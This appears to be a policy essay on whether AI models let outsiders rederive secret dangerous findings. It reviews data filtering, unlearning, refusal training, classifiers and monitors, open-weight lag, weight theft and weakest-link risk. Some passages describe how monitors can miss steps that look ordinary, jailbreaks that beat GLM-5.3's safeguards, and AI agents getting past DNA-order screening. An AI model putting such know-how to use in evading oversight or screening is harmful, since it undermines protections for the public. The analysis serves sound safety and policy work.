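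Neither laboratory trial shows how much the models of late 2026 can help a beginner, or how much any model can help a trained biologist, whom the review expects to benefit more. The Cambridge trial is also a poor basis for permanent containment, because nine of its 153 complete beginners finished the core sequence in eight weeks, five of them with only the internet to help. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and the tasks were separate and in places simplified, so none of them showed that they could run such a project alone. Even so, a barrier that one beginner in seventeen can pass can only reduce the number of people who might use a finding.

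### Choosing the next experiment

AI has been good for some time at answering questions about why experiments fail. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The Cambridge trial, which began a few months later, included o3, so such scores evidently don't translate directly into help for a beginner. A specialist had written the questions and included the relevant facts, which a beginner may not notice, let alone mention. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the tests have also become too easy to tell newer models apart, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks.

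A data-bound finding requires a series of well-chosen experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. The agents were given everything the laboratory had known at the time and asked what to do next. The best performers, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, though one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

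Reilly and colleagues graded the agents against the laboratory's own decisions, so an agent could lose marks for a different but equally sensible choice. Even so, the result resembles the one from the simulated worlds with altered physics, where models also had trouble choosing which experiment to run. Further training may remove the weakness here too.

Choosing experiments better reduces the number needed but does not make each one faster. Cells, for example, still take just as long to grow. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes tests in biomedicine as slow, costly and only partly informative.

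Automation can reduce some of the waiting by running experiments in parallel. The outsider with 1,000 equally likely answers needs at least ten yes-or-no experiments. If each takes a week and depends on the result of the last, ten experiments take ten weeks. A laboratory that could test all 1,000 candidates side by side would have the answer in one week, but would use far more materials. Parallel testing doesn't help with questions about what happens over many years, or questions that nobody could test without causing the harm in question.

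### Robots that learn from demonstrations

MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument depends on people holding the skills, because people forget, retire and die. Laboratory robots may change that. *BioAgent* (2026) describes an AI system that breaks a laboratory procedure into skills, identifies the ones it lacks, and prompts a person to demonstrate them. Learning the 20 types of skill needed for its first task took 180 demonstrations and six hours of human time. The second task needed 24 types, of which the system reused 17 unchanged, revised two and learned five. This took less than two hours of human time.

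The two tasks shared most of their skills, so an unrelated task would save less. But once a system has stored a skill as software, the skill doesn't fade without practice, and anyone with the files and a similar robot can in principle copy it. Someone still has to demonstrate the skill to the robot first. Systems like this could therefore spread skills that many laboratories already have, but a skill known only to a small secret group would stay with that group until someone else worked it out.

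People can also do the physical work themselves and get the expertise from AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists systems that guide a person through laboratory work using smart glasses, and cites a 2025 paper by Brent and McKelvey that disputes the existence of a tacit-knowledge barrier. It adds that none of this work demonstrates making a weapon from start to finish. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes what is for now the usual division of labour, in which AI directs some experiments and people carry them out.

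Some automated laboratories take orders through software. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that, together with AI scientists, they could let untrusted customers bypass the need for hands-on skill. But a laboratory's operator can check who is ordering and refuse suspicious work, which nobody can do to a person practising at home. The same paper proposes that such laboratories automatically halt an order and call in human reviewers when a model predicts that the product would be toxic. Comparing orders with a list of known dangers would miss anything new. Remote laboratories therefore weaken the barrier of skill but give operators a chance to stop misuse, though only while capable robots are too expensive for people to buy their own.

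### Where materials are scarce

Nuclear weapons show how much protection scarce materials can give once a design is known. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists processing plants, money, and institutions that can manage a large construction project alongside a country's other needs as requirements. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that the technology for producing bomb material is specialised and conspicuous, whereas equipment for biological work is sold commercially because hospitals, universities and companies use it too. She concludes that nuclear weapons have two barriers, materials and skill, while biological weapons have only skill. She meant this as reassurance about how much skill matters, but it becomes a reason to worry if AI and robots weaken the skill barrier.

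The protection that remains after a finding gets out varies enormously with the kind of finding.

| Kind of finding | Experiments | Practical skill | Materials and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, such as an attack on a cipher | None | None at a bench | A computer, sometimes a very large one |
| Software | Few or none | None at a bench | A computer, sometimes data |
| Chemistry and biology | Often needed, and slow | A real obstacle for beginners, and shrinking | Mostly ordinary goods, with some controls |
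| Nuclear weapons | Needed for advanced designs | Considerable, less for a crude device | Scarce, expensive and conspicuous |

In the first two rows, someone who rederives the finding has nearly everything needed to use it. Even a biological finding can belong there. Some developers of AI tools for biology publish only part of how their tools work, partly to prevent misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a test of whether coding agents can reconstruct such tools from limited public information. According to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), success would undermine safeguards that rely on keeping a tool closed. But the tool would still only produce a design, and making the designed molecule belongs in the third row.

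People who study these risks do not expect harm to rise in proportion to skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the Cambridge trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. They associated that result with a doubling of the chance of an outbreak caused by people. Presumably they thought that other obstacles, or a shortage of people who want to cause an outbreak, would limit the increase. Their judgement is about the near future, however, and the extra risk would accumulate if the yearly chance stayed doubled.

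Of the three barriers, skill is the most likely to be weakened by AI and robots, and governments can do little to preserve it without also holding back medicine. Experiments will get cheaper and better chosen but will still take time. Control over materials doesn't depend on what outsiders know, so a government can maintain it after a finding becomes known, provided it keeps up with new ways of getting around it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents beat the median human expert on a set of tests that included getting past the screening of DNA orders.

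A discovery can also end scarcity. Wartime uranium enrichment plants were among the largest buildings in the world. The centrifuges that replaced them fit into far smaller buildings and use far less electricity. A still easier method, if one exists, would itself be a dangerous finding, and perhaps a derivation-bound one.

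## Can an AI model be useful yet unable to rederive a given finding?

Someone who uses AI to rederive a finding depends on what the model can and will do, and the developer has some control over both. A restricted model would help containment if it could still do most useful work but could not or would not derive one particular result. Developers have four main ways to restrict a model.

| Restriction | When the developer applies it | What it takes away |
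|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before the main training | Facts, and skills that depend on them |
| Unlearning | After the main training | Easy access to facts, which often remain in the model |
| Refusal training | After the main training | Willingness to answer |
| Input and output filters | While people use the model | Answers that the filter recognises as dangerous |

### Leaving material out

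A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the effect of removing a dangerous subject from that text. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For the filtered models, a program searched the training data for documents containing at least two terms from a list of biological keywords. The stricter filter discarded all of these documents, about 8 per cent of the total. In the last part of training, a milder filter kept those that a small text-classifying model classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

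The test questions covered biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Many could be answered without knowing the biology, and a model that always chose the longest of the four answers would score 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and asked some questions without showing the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance when the options were not shown together, and their scores outside biology did not fall.

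The filtered models also withstood about 300 million tokens of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not a large amount for someone who already has computers and expertise, though they think good training material might be hard to get. The filtered models could also use information they were given, and did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer.

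Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. An article about farming could stay in the data without its phrase about hepatitis. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to training with only 30 times less compute. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Performance fell slightly in biology and hardly at all in other subjects.

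Filtering worked better as the models got larger, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse. A much larger model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, as the early language model GPT-2 learned basic French from stray phrases in English documents.

Developers can also actively suppress a subject during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Restoring the medical knowledge to a one-billion-parameter model then took over 20 times as much further training as it did after filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues had less success when they tried to teach their models false biology, because this often raised the filtered models' scores on the real questions.

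### Forgetting, refusing and screening

One leading unlearning technique trains a model until its internal response to text on the unwanted subject looks random, while keeping its response to other text the same. In Rathi and Radford's comparison, this reduced a model's apparent knowledge of medicine more than filtering the training data did. But the model regained that knowledge with about one-thirteenth of the further training needed by a model trained on data from their best filter.

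O'Brien and colleagues found stronger evidence that such methods hide knowledge without removing it. They tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, and found that its effect quickly wore off when they trained the model further on unrelated text. That text could not have taught the model the biology, so the model must still have had most of that knowledge.

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold hazardous knowledge without trying to remove it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes training a model to refuse hazardous questions unless a special marker is present. The operator's software puts the marker at the start of the model's reply, where users can't write. If a user pastes the marker into a question, the model still refuses. The scheme protects the knowledge only while the operator controls that software.

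Filtering training data is a poor substitute for refusal training. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into behaving badly. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. A model can show those tendencies without knowing any particular fact.

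However, filtering training data and training a model to refuse can work well together. Rathi and Radford removed medical tokens from some models' training data, then trained both these and unfiltered models in the same way to refuse health questions. The filtered models refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered ones, and were no more likely to refuse other questions.

Operators of closed models can also run classifiers that check each request and reply and block any that look dangerous. This leaves the model's knowledge and skills intact. Rathi and Radford note that people still find easy jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past the safeguards.

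### A fact and the ability to derive it

These experiments mostly tested whether models could recall what the developers had removed. A test for containment should instead measure whether a model can work out a finding that has stayed secret, and so was never in the public training data. The developer can remove only the prerequisite science.

Suppose a developer deletes every text stating that 8,051 is 83 times 97. A model that can divide will find the factors again by trying the first 23 primes, and the only way to prevent this is to remove division, along with most of the model's other arithmetic. If the developer instead deletes every text that gives the height of a certain mountain, the model can't calculate the height to the nearest metre, however good it is at geology, unless other texts reveal it indirectly, as the distances to other cities revealed Paris. Deleting the texts that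 state a fact can therefore be enough if the fact is data-bound, but if it is derivation-bound, the developer has to remove the ability to derive it.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce the ability to find and exploit software flaws in Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in the autumn of 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company saw this ability improve steadily, although nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

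Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. Each model had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts per task. The version without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81 per cent. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent. The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3.

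The nature of the task probably explains much of this. Whether an attack works depends on the program's code, and the test supplied the code along with a short hint, so the remaining difficulty was deriving the answer. That required a thorough understanding of how programs behave, which is also what makes a coding model useful.

Another possible explanation is that the model kept security knowledge from its original pretraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more training, so the cuts probably didn't remove what K3 had already learned. Filtering from the start might have lowered the score further. But K3 had the same pretraining and scored only 33.3 per cent. Most of the gain came with the later training, from which Moonshot had removed the security material, although that training may partly have taught the model to use security knowledge it already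 had.

In *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), a Reuters story, Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It did not set out to make a model that couldn't hack. It also says the best closed models are still ahead. Its standard can slow the spread of hacking ability, but it allows open models to become more dangerous whenever closed ones do.

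### Where a narrow cut works

Narrow cuts to training data are better suited to biology, because many biological facts have to be learned from data rather than derived. Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and developers usually publish their weights. The training data for one such model, Evo 2, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The training data for ESM3-open excludes many viral proteins.

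Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured the effect of such a cut. They trained versions of a third model, ESM-2, with and without viral proteins, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger models predicted the effects of mutations better. For non-viral proteins, the filtered models improved with size 99 per cent as much as the unfiltered models did, but for viral proteins they improved only 36 per cent as much.

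Leaving out data on some virus families had little effect on predictions about the others. The models evidently needed data from a family to do well on it, as one would expect if the facts are data-bound.

The filtered models still improved somewhat on viral proteins without having seen any. Filtering also harmed predictions of whether a mutated protein stays stable less than predictions of how the mutation affects a virus's fitness. Stability presumably depends more on physics that all proteins share, so a model can learn more about it from harmless ones. The damage varied widely by family. One family accounted for more than three-quarters of the largest model's loss in predicting viral sequences, and for some families filtering made almost no difference to predictions about mutations.

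Further training on the missing sequences, most of which are public, restored the lost performance with little compute. Larger models needed more compute, which might become an obstacle for much larger ones. Even successfully removing data-bound facts from an open-weight model therefore protects only against users who don't have the data.

To prevent a model from deriving a derivation-bound finding, a developer would have to weaken the model's knowledge of a whole field. Rathi and Radford's experiment shows that this is possible when the field is fairly separate from others. Their filtered models could hardly answer a medical question but did about as well as unfiltered models in most other subjects. A company that sells a coding assistant might lose few customers by leaving out virology, but one that sells an assistant for medical research can't leave it out, because its customers are the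 people who most need the prerequisite science.

Other findings don't depend on a separate field that could be removed from a model's knowledge. A model too weak to notice the simple arithmetic behind differential cryptanalysis would be of little use to programmers or mathematicians. A model that knew nothing about lattices would probably have found the attack on HAWK harder to discover. But a strong reasoner might reinvent some of the missing mathematics, and nobody knows how much would have to be removed to prevent it from finding the attack.

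We can't answer this from the filtering experiments. The filtered models, like the models trained only on historical text, were too weak to derive much, so we learn little from their failures. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model could answer half of the biology questions. A more useful experiment would be a version of Yang's unlearning test in which a frontier model never saw the result or some of its prerequisites in training. This would be expensive because the developer would have to pretrain a frontier model for it.

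Even a developer willing to filter broadly would have trouble choosing what to remove. Rathi and Radford call filtering "a blunt instrument" because their classifier looks for text about a subject, while a model may gain an ability from text that looks unrelated to it. *Position* (2026) similarly distinguishes specific facts or events, which a keyword filter can remove fairly easily, from abstract concepts, which take more sophisticated tools. The paper mainly warns that governments could use the same methods for censorship. That risk grows as filtering becomes broader, since a developer who can make a model ignorant of a whole field can do the same with a political subject.

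### A model that knows but does not tell

Supporters of restriction can accept all this and reply that containment doesn't require a model that is unable to rederive the finding. If the operator keeps the weights, and people can reach the model only through the operator's software, the operator needs only to stop dangerous answers from reaching the wrong people, however well the model reasons.

Several proposals would give trusted users access to sensitive knowledge withheld from the public. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one, made by adding the missing material to the filtered model rather than training from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive documents in a database that the model may consult only for trusted users. One model can then serve both groups because a filtered model can still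 use documents it is given, although this ability is a weakness when anyone can run the model.

Monitoring can also reveal attempts to rederive a secret, because anyone who uses a company's model leaves a record of every request. Rathi and Radford add that a model lacking knowledge of a subject would have to reason about it at length, which gives a monitor more chances to notice the attempt.

Suppose a derivation takes 20 steps and the monitor has a 20 per cent chance of noticing each one. The whole derivation then has about a 1 per cent chance (0.8²⁰) of getting through. This assumes that every step looks at least slightly suspicious and that the monitor's mistakes are independent. If most of the steps look like ordinary mathematics, the monitor may miss all of them for the same reason. Even at 1 per cent, 100 attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one success. The operator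 can lower these odds by closing the accounts of people it catches, but containment is permanent only if nobody ever succeeds.

A monitor also has to know what to look for. An operator can easily describe a known danger to the people who build its classifiers, but describing a contained finding to them would spread the secret, and so would training the model to refuse questions about it. The holder could instead ask the operator to monitor questions about a whole field, such as attacks on a certain kind of cipher. This reveals less, but it still tells the operator roughly what the secret is about, and it flags many honest researchers.

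The reply depends on the operator staying in control, as tests of Kimi K3 illustrate. NIST, the US standards agency, published a comparison of K3's hacking skills with those of other models. TechInformed reports that the testers switched off the closed American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions, and that K3's own safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks. Moonshot has since published K3's weights, so it can't add a monitor to the copies that other people run.

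Controls on customers don't restrict the operator either. Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses with models that the public could not use, so filtering public requests would not have prevented those discoveries. Even if a closed, monitored model keeps a finding from customers, the company's own researchers can still derive it, deliberately or by accident. Keeping it secret therefore also depends on the discretion of researchers at every company with a capable enough model.

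## Does one unrestricted model defeat the restrictions on all the others?

If keeping a secret depends on the discretion of researchers at every capable company, any one of them can reveal it. Restrictions on models have the same weakness. Even if dozens of developers filter their training data and monitor their customers, someone who wants the finding can use a model from a developer who does neither.

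Economists call this a weakest-link structure. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared ways in which people's separate efforts can combine into something they all share. Economists usually assume that the efforts add up, as donations to a lifeboat fund do. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides:

X = min(x₁, x₂, …, x_N),

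where xᵢ is the contribution of member i. If many landowners each build a stretch of sea wall, for example, the wall holds back the water only up to its lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, everyone gets what the largest contributor provides, as when several laboratories look for a cure and one success is enough.

Containment is only as strong as the least restricted model when a single rederivation defeats the purpose of secrecy. That happens if one person could do the damage alone, or if the finder can copy the result to everyone else, as with a proof or a piece of code. This doesn't apply to a finding that is hard to pass on and dangerous only if many people have it.

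Hirshleifer found that people neglect a shared good less under the weakest-link rule than when efforts add up. He used this to explain why people act so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. But the incentive works only while people expect the others to do their part. Under the strict rule, a developer who sees a rival release an unrestricted model gains no safety by restricting its own, and may lose customers.

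### Five actors or fifty

The strict rule treats the least restricted actor as certain to succeed. Suppose instead that each of N independent actors has a chance p of rederiving the finding in a given year. The chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at 1 per cent, the risk grows quickly with the number of actors and the number of years.

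| Actors | Within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.6% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 39% | 92% |
| 50 | 39% | 99.3% | Virtually certain |

Suppose that 49 of the 50 actors restrict their models so well that they never rederive the finding, while the last leaves its model unrestricted. The yearly risk falls from 39 per cent to 1 per cent, so the restrictions are still useful for delaying rederivation. Permanent containment still fails, because a risk of 1 per cent a year becomes 63 per cent over a century.

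The calculation changes if the last developer publishes its model's weights. N then includes everyone who uses the model to look for the finding. If 10,000 people tried, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success a year, at least one would almost certainly succeed in the first year. An unrestricted model can therefore undo most of what the other 49 developers achieved if it is published, but may not if one company keeps it private.

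### When the actors are not independent

Real developers train their systems on much the same public text, use many of the same published methods and buy from the same few suppliers. In the extreme case, fifty actors would run identical systems in identical ways, and all would succeed or fail together. The chance of at least one success would then be 1 per cent a year, the same as for a single actor. But the number of successes would still average one every two years, because whenever one actor rederived the finding, all fifty would.

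The same things also make the finding easy or hard for every actor, so their chances of deriving it are not independent. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody can derive it from the public record, and otherwise each of fifty actors has a 2 per cent chance a year. The average chance per actor is still 1 per cent a year, but the risk that at least one derives it within ten years is about 50 per cent, compared with 99 per cent if their chances were independent. If none of them has derived it after ten years, they almost certainly cannot do so with their present models and data.

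Some companies also train their models on the answers of a rival's stronger model, which is called distillation. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies say that six AI companies based in China distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. Distillation can spread an ability without anyone stealing weights. The new model may also inherit some of the original's gaps, because it can't learn from answers the original never gives, though its developer can fill those gaps from other sources.

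A safeguard that many actors share can reduce the risk from all of them. If all fifty had to go through one supplier who stopped nine attempts in ten, the yearly risk would fall from 39 to 4.9 per cent, about the same as if 45 of them had given up. However, a flaw in the supplier's screening would affect all fifty, and the safeguard is of little use unless it covers the least restricted actors. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly does not yet cover open ones.

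### Who could try?

Few companies build the most capable models. Interconnects AI, a newsletter by the researcher Nathan Lambert, counts four substantive providers of closed models and describes the open-weight field as far more crowded. In a ranking from 1 September 2026 in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models were closed and the next four were open. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) names Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai) as developers of open-weight models, and Amazon published the weights of its model Ergo in December. That makes about ten developers. Far more people can run the models whose weights have been published.

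How soon those people can do what the best closed models do depends on how far the open-weight models lag behind.

| Estimate | Published | Ability compared | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
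| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |

The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) and are based on when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because no better open model had come out. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's estimates since 2025, listed in *Open-weight models*, show no sign of the general gap widening beyond a few months.

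The hacking estimates show how quickly a large jump at the frontier can spread to open models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models' lag at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and at 4 to 7 months for models released by June 2026. It warned that open models might not repeat the leap that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which scores 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-5.5 scores 162 and Mythos Preview 165, but they caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

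The true lag may be longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Contamination of the public tests may explain the difference. Raschka notes that companies' unreleased models could make the true lag longer still. Even so, if the best public model can rederive a secret, an open-weight model could probably do the same within about a year.

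If the model with the weakest restrictions is closed, its developer can strengthen them later, but an open model's restrictions stay as weak as they were on the day of its release because the developer can't withdraw it.

### Stolen weights and Chinese laboratories

A thief who copies a closed model's weights doesn't have to wait for an open model to catch up, and may get a model the company never released. The Financial Times reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic are highly vulnerable to state hackers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from RAND, a research institute. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal groups but can't reliably stop skilled government hackers.

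A government that stole a model would have good reasons not to share it, so a theft would probably add one well-equipped actor rather than thousands. One is enough to defeat restrictions that a country uses to keep a secret from that government. The government can also run the model without the owner's filters or monitoring.

China may not need to steal a model, because Chinese models have already helped find weaknesses in proposed encryption standards. The Chinese government published 119 proposals for new standards in September 2026 and invited researchers to attack them. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a list of 556 security findings that researchers in Finland and China compiled from the first two months. The researchers credit Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical. A Z.ai model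 contributed to 56 of the 63. Shanghai AI Laboratory says its model found weaknesses in three proposals.

These are much easier targets than the encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in, which specialists had studied for far longer. Some of the flaws were also in the proposals' software rather than their mathematics. So the list shows that capable groups outside the reach of American officials are already searching in the same field, but not that a Chinese model could find the withheld weaknesses.

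### Will the finder keep quiet?

A rederivation harms nobody if the finder keeps it secret and doesn't act on it. If only one finder in ten published the result or acted on it, fifty actors would pose a yearly risk of 4.9 per cent, the same as with the supplier who stops nine attempts in ten. It is encouraging that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported the cryptographic weaknesses they found to the government.

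Good intentions offer less protection than they seem to, though. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, where any one of them can take a step that affects the rest. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, because the person who goes ahead tends to be the one who most overrates the benefits. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the winner is the bidder who valued the item most and so may have paid too much.

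Suppose ten well-meaning people have each rederived a finding that ought to stay secret, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a principle of conformity, under which people give weight to what the others would decide. Someone who has rederived a secret would find this principle hard to apply, because they may not know who else has it and can't ask without revealing it.

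*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support the principle. If people are usually too reluctant to act against their group, the few who do so may do more good than harm. Steven Bellovin, who withheld his attack on internet addresses, came to think that his silence had mostly delayed the defences. These objections concern whether a secret is worth keeping, but containment has failed once someone publishes it, even if publishing was the right decision.

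Developers already disagree in this way about releasing models. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 on safety grounds, and a researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed no Chinese laboratory had done this before. The company said it had added several layers of protection. After the release, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Anthropic, which published the paper, competes with Z.ai and had limited its own comparable model to a small group of trusted users.

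The release of GLM-5.3 has not led to a catastrophe. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) argues that releasing Mythos Preview's weights in April would have sped up existing trouble rather than created a new kind. An attacker who finds a browser flaw, for example, must still set up a website and get people to visit it. Lambert wrote this after a burst of serious security flaws that some called "Black October", and admits to being nervous about the prediction. His argument applies better to ordinary software flaws, which defenders can repair one at a time, than to a recipe for ruin.

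Falling costs make silence less protective. If they increased the number of actors from fifty to 500, the yearly risk would return to 39 per cent, even if nine in ten finders kept quiet. The share who keep quiet would probably fall too, because a person who needs only a cheap computer may have none of the lawyers, reputation or regular contact with officials that a large company has.

### Searches that only a few can afford

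Few actors can attempt a derivation that takes enormous computing power. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If an attempt needs a noticeable fraction of the world's total, a handful of companies and governments decide whether it happens, and agreements to restrict it are easier to reach.

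But a smaller actor may only need more time. If the work divides evenly, a group with an equally good model but only 100 agents could repeat OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search in about a year.

The amount of computing that counts as enormous also changes. Bogaart and her co-authors report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, even a brute-force search that used 1 per cent of one year's new capacity would use about 0.01 per cent of the capacity added five years later.

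Open-weight models can cut the price further once they catch up. AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices and provide little evidence about tasks that only the closed models could solve.

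### Do defenders get there first?

If the most capable models are closed, their developers can let defenders use them before attackers get anything as good. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted users found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, and GLM-5.3 did not arrive until August. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

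Open models may help defenders too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

Publishing a fix for a flaw can reveal the flaw to attackers, even when defenders found it first. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws behind the fixes and produced working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 in computing each. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a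 year on average. If the price of these attacks fell as fast, the same attack would cost less than $80 after one year. Mozilla could send out fixes sooner, but it can't avoid publishing them if its code is open.

The head start is long enough only if defenders can finish their repairs before open-weight models catch up. A few months is enough for a browser that updates itself. But most organisations may take about four years to replace the encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in, and open-weight models may be only months behind. The head start could still be much longer than the measured lag if the two companies used models far ahead of their public ones, or computing that few others can afford. If there is no defence against a finding, the frontier developers can only keep it secret, however long their head start.

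## Would withholding the underlying science make rederivation harder?

Restricting models doesn't change the public record, so anyone with a capable unrestricted model can still reason from it. Someone who wants to contain a finding could also try to keep prerequisite science out of that record. These results are harmless in themselves, but an outsider would need them to rederive the finding.

Withholding science can prevent a rederivation only if it happens early, while the finding still depends on data that isn't public. Once the public record is enough to settle the finding, outsiders have everything they need, and withholding new results can only make the derivation longer.

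### Cutting every route

A route to a dangerous finding is a set of results that together are enough to derive it. Withholding one result blocks every route that uses it, but an outsider needs only one open route. To prevent rederivation, the holder therefore has to withhold at least one result from every route.

Suppose there are three ways to rederive a finding, each using results that haven't been published yet. Route 1 needs A and B, route 2 needs A and C, and route 3 needs D and E. Among peaceful research projects, 40 need A, 5 need B, 10 need C, 15 need D and 60 need E, and no project needs more than one. If all five results were published, the three routes would cost an outsider $100,000, $300,000 and $1 million in AI reasoning, respectively.

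| Results withheld | Routes left open | Peaceful projects harmed | Outsider's cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | $100,000 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 5 | $300,000 |
| B and C | 3 | 15 | $1 million |
| B, C and D | None | 30 | None |

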